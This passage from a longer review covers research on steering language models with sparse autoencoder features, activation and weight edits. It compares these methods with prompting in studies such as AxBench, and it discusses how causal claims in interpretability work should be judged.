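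These edits were well-defined, since the rule fixed the change to the activations at every token, but predicting their effects from the features' labels failed. Durmus and colleagues also tried steering with prompts on the abortion and immigration questions and found side effects similar to those from steering features. Some of the spillover may therefore come from the model's associations between topics, which any method of steering would trigger. The study could detect only the side effects that its few benchmarks measured, and its estimates were noisy because they used ten sampled answers per question.

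### Comparisons with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *AxBench*, testing steering at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of public SAE features. The model had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into its reply. A second language model gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

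The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a fluent, relevant reply that never mentions the concept gets 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. They also measured how well most methods detect a concept in a text.

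| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trained edit to weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
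| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples made detection much better but steering slightly worse. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAE results, because automatic labelling tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

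In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between successful steering and coherent text. They gave four models 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", and steered them towards ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga. They counted an edit as successful if the topic appeared in the text. A language model rated coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human readers' ratings.

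The best methods used the logit lens, which translates activations into next-word predictions, and a refined version called the tuned lens. They succeeded about 50 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively, when coherence stayed within one point of the unedited average. SAE features, probes and steering vectors offered a worse trade-off between success and coherence, and asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than all of these methods. The SAE results were weak partly because some features were mislabelled. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to represent beans. Bhalla and colleagues also replaced the activations with the edited SAE reconstruction, so even a very weak SAE edit changed the activations considerably.

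SAE edits moved the activations in directions nearly perpendicular to those of logit-lens edits for the same topic, even when both succeeded. Very different edits can therefore make the model mention yoga, for example. An edit's success is evidence that it can produce the word, but doesn't show that its direction is the only yoga direction.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute much of the poor performance to choosing the wrong features. They start with the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the output. They then compute two scores:

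- The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The *output score* comes from an experiment. They strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how likely the model is to produce one of the 20 tokens next.

They scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Early-layer features often had high input scores, and late-layer features often had high output scores. Middle-layer features tended to score low on both, and few features scored high on both. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it made the model write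 a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

Removing features with low output scores made steering more successful, while removing the same number at random did not. On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, the results were as follows:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
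| LoRA, reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they removed any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain that part. Filtering raised the average from their own unfiltered scores by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the test, while the LoRA averages include every concept. The result supports screening features with a small steering experiment before use, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs can steer towards any concept a developer chooses.

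Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They labeled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. After excluding features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best feature-tag matches for each site. On several sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

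The LoRA scores came from a different set of concepts, and the new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure also starts from features with good labels, so it doesn't show how often a given concept has a usable feature. But the scores for the concept's presence alone were close to those for prompting, so the new labels were mostly accurate descriptions of what the features produce.

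Dropping the output score from the procedure made little difference, which is surprising because Arad and colleagues had found that activations were a poor guide to steering. Arad and colleagues measured activations on individual tokens, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how often a feature was active across a whole post, which may favour features for broad topics. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed models.

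### Why removing one feature may change nothing

Steering and ablation can give opposite impressions of the same feature. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents the speaker when it answers as the default assistant, plays a role such as a janitor or a talking dog, or writes a story. One feature they found makes the model validate and comfort the user. It was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the assistant and for every role.

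In a preliminary check, they found that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew was tied to it, though they report no figures. They suggest that the SAE may have split one property among several features, so removing one leaves the others in place. They also suggest that the model may recover the information from other tokens.

To see how this affects the two kinds of experiment, suppose two features, with contributions a and b, both push the model towards comforting the user. The model comforts the user whenever a + b is above 1, and each contribution peaks at 2.

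| Starting state | Edit | a | b | a + b | Comforts the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | None | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Both active | Ablate the first feature | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both active | Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Both active | Subtract 4 from the first | −2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Both inactive | Add 4 to the first | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |

Danilov and colleagues steered by adding or subtracting twice a feature's peak value, as in the last two rows. Subtraction works here because it also cancels the second feature's contribution, so it does more than remove the first. If ablating a feature has no effect, the model can produce the behaviour without that feature on the tested prompts. Successful steering shows that moving the activations along the feature's direction is enough to change the behaviour. Neither result measures how much the feature contributes without intervention.

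Steering avoids the false negatives of ablation but can produce false positives, because a strong push in almost any direction changes what the model does. Danilov and colleagues generated 72 texts per feature from 12 prompts and grouped these into six sets of 12 by prompt type and steering direction. They kept a feature only if at least 10 of the 12 texts in at least two sets showed the same effect. When they applied this test to 50 random directions in each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 passed.

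Most real features had a clear effect across at least four groups, but most of the random directions that passed did not. Some real features also made the model behave more like the assistant, and none of these random directions did. In the later two layers, however, only about 2 per cent and 1 per cent of the real features that passed had this effect. With only 30 and 20 random directions to compare, one would expect to see none even if random directions had the effect just as often. The control is therefore informative mainly for the earliest layer, where about 7 per cent of the real features that passed had the effect.

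When several features carry the same information, ablating them together is a better test than ablating only one. Some behaviours have few backups, though. Marks and colleagues eliminated a model's performance on verb agreement by ablating only a few components of its feature circuit. They also used group ablation to improve a classifier that predicts a person's profession. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could rely on gender. A person inspected the features the classifier used and chose those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Ablating them made the classifier generalise better.

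Feature splitting also affects steering. In experiments with several methods and tasks, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy. Features whose directions were close to that of a linear probe tended to steer about equally well, so it can help to add related features that a ranking by those scores leaves out.

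### Edits that persist in the weights

An activation edit works only while software applies it as the model runs, whereas a weight edit becomes part of the model. For the simplest kind of steering, the two differ only in how the edit is stored, because adding 5d to a layer's output at every token has the same effect as permanently adding 5d to that layer's constant term.

Other weight edits depend on the input. Methods such as ROME add the product of two vectors, u and k, to a weight matrix W. For an input x, the output becomes

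(W + ukᵀ)x = Wx + (k · x)u.

This is steering along u with strength k · x. The vector k determines how strongly the edit applies to an input, and u is the direction it adds, much like the encoder and decoder directions of an SAE feature but without a threshold. Suppose an edit makes the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and k · x is 1 on the sentence used to make the edit but 0.2 on a paraphrase. The paraphrase then gets only a fifth of the change, and the model may answer Paris again. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier findings that edited facts revert on paraphrases and that separate edits do not combine reliably.

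A researcher can know which activation to change without knowing which weights to change. For example, if a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both inputs are 1 on a given prompt, adding 1 to either weight or 0.5 to each would raise its activation by 1.

| Weight edit | Change when x = (1, 1) | Change when x = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise w₁ by 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise w₂ by 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Raise both by ½ | +1 | +½ |

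All three produce the requested activation on that prompt but have different effects on another prompt. The weight edit is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a change in total cholesterol, and it has the further problem of staying in place for every later prompt.

The evidence also suggests that where a model stores information is a poor guide to where to edit the model. Bhalla and colleagues mention earlier work that found activation patching, the usual way to locate information, of limited use for editing models. ROME, as noted earlier, can change a fact by editing layers that don't appear to store it. A successful weight edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in those weights.

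Weight edits can still work without any attempt to locate a feature. In AxBench, LoRA learned weight changes from examples of the desired text and steered much better than SAE features. LoReFT learned from the same examples but edited activations, and it did better still, so acting on activations does not by itself explain why SAE steering did badly. A steering vector trained to make the desired text more likely scored only 0.026, which shows that learning from examples does not guarantee success.

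### How to judge an edit

Researchers disagree about what else they should know about an edit that works. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers choose measurable tasks where success would mean progress towards their real goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. The group distrusts internal measures such as reconstruction error, sparsity and the quality of automatic labels.

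The steering experiments strongly support this view. In AxBench, some of the directions that best detect a concept were among the worst for steering. Anthropic found its usable range of −5 to 5 by testing the steered model, not by examining the SAE. A developer choosing between a prompt and a steering vector needs to know which works better and what else each one changes, not whether the vector is the model's unique representation of a concept.

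Joshi and colleagues reply that good results on a test don't show when an edit will stop working. A test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations of the good results under which the edit would still fail at its real goal. For example, other researchers have found that classifiers built on SAE features can fail on data unlike their training data. Before using a model where failure could be dangerous, developers need to know which assumption to check and what would happen if it were false.

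They therefore ask researchers to state three things. The *estimand* is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. The *intervention class* is the set of changes the study's claim covers. The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that researchers cannot distinguish using the evidence.

They also distinguish three levels of causal claim, following Pearl. The first is association, which is supported if certain activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. The second is intervention. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, the experiment supports a claim about the effect of that change on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new attacks. The third is counterfactual and concerns a particular case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse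 a request that it answered.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Readers could take about half of them to mean more than the method supports. The researchers blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings, because a word such as "encodes" can describe a correlation or a causal role.

A pragmatist can object that these standards are hard to meet, and Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. Some counterfactuals about networks are easy to check, though, because one can rerun the same prompt with a fully specified edit. Counterfactual claims about "the refusal feature" are harder to check, because an edit to it can be carried out in many ways.

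The required precision also depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the right group of dimensions for a set of related concepts, while editing a single fact requires separating each variable from the others. The pragmatic approach may therefore be enough when a developer can test an edit on the kinds of prompt the model will receive. The case for Joshi and colleagues' stricter standard is strongest when a claim goes beyond the tested prompts or concerns how the model works.

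Stating the three things takes little effort even when the assumptions are hard to verify. Anthropic's result for the "gender bias awareness" feature, for example, could read as follows:

- *Quantity estimated:* the average change in the age-bias score on BBQ when the steering strength goes from −5 to 5.
- *Interventions covered:* adding a multiple of this SAE feature's direction at every token, including the user's question.
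- *Explanations not ruled out:* the model may associate gender bias with age bias, the direction may overlap with those of other features, or the edit may change how the model interprets the question.

As a follow-up experiment, Anthropic proposes steering only the tokens of the model's reply. This would show whether the age-bias score still rises when the model reads the question without steering.
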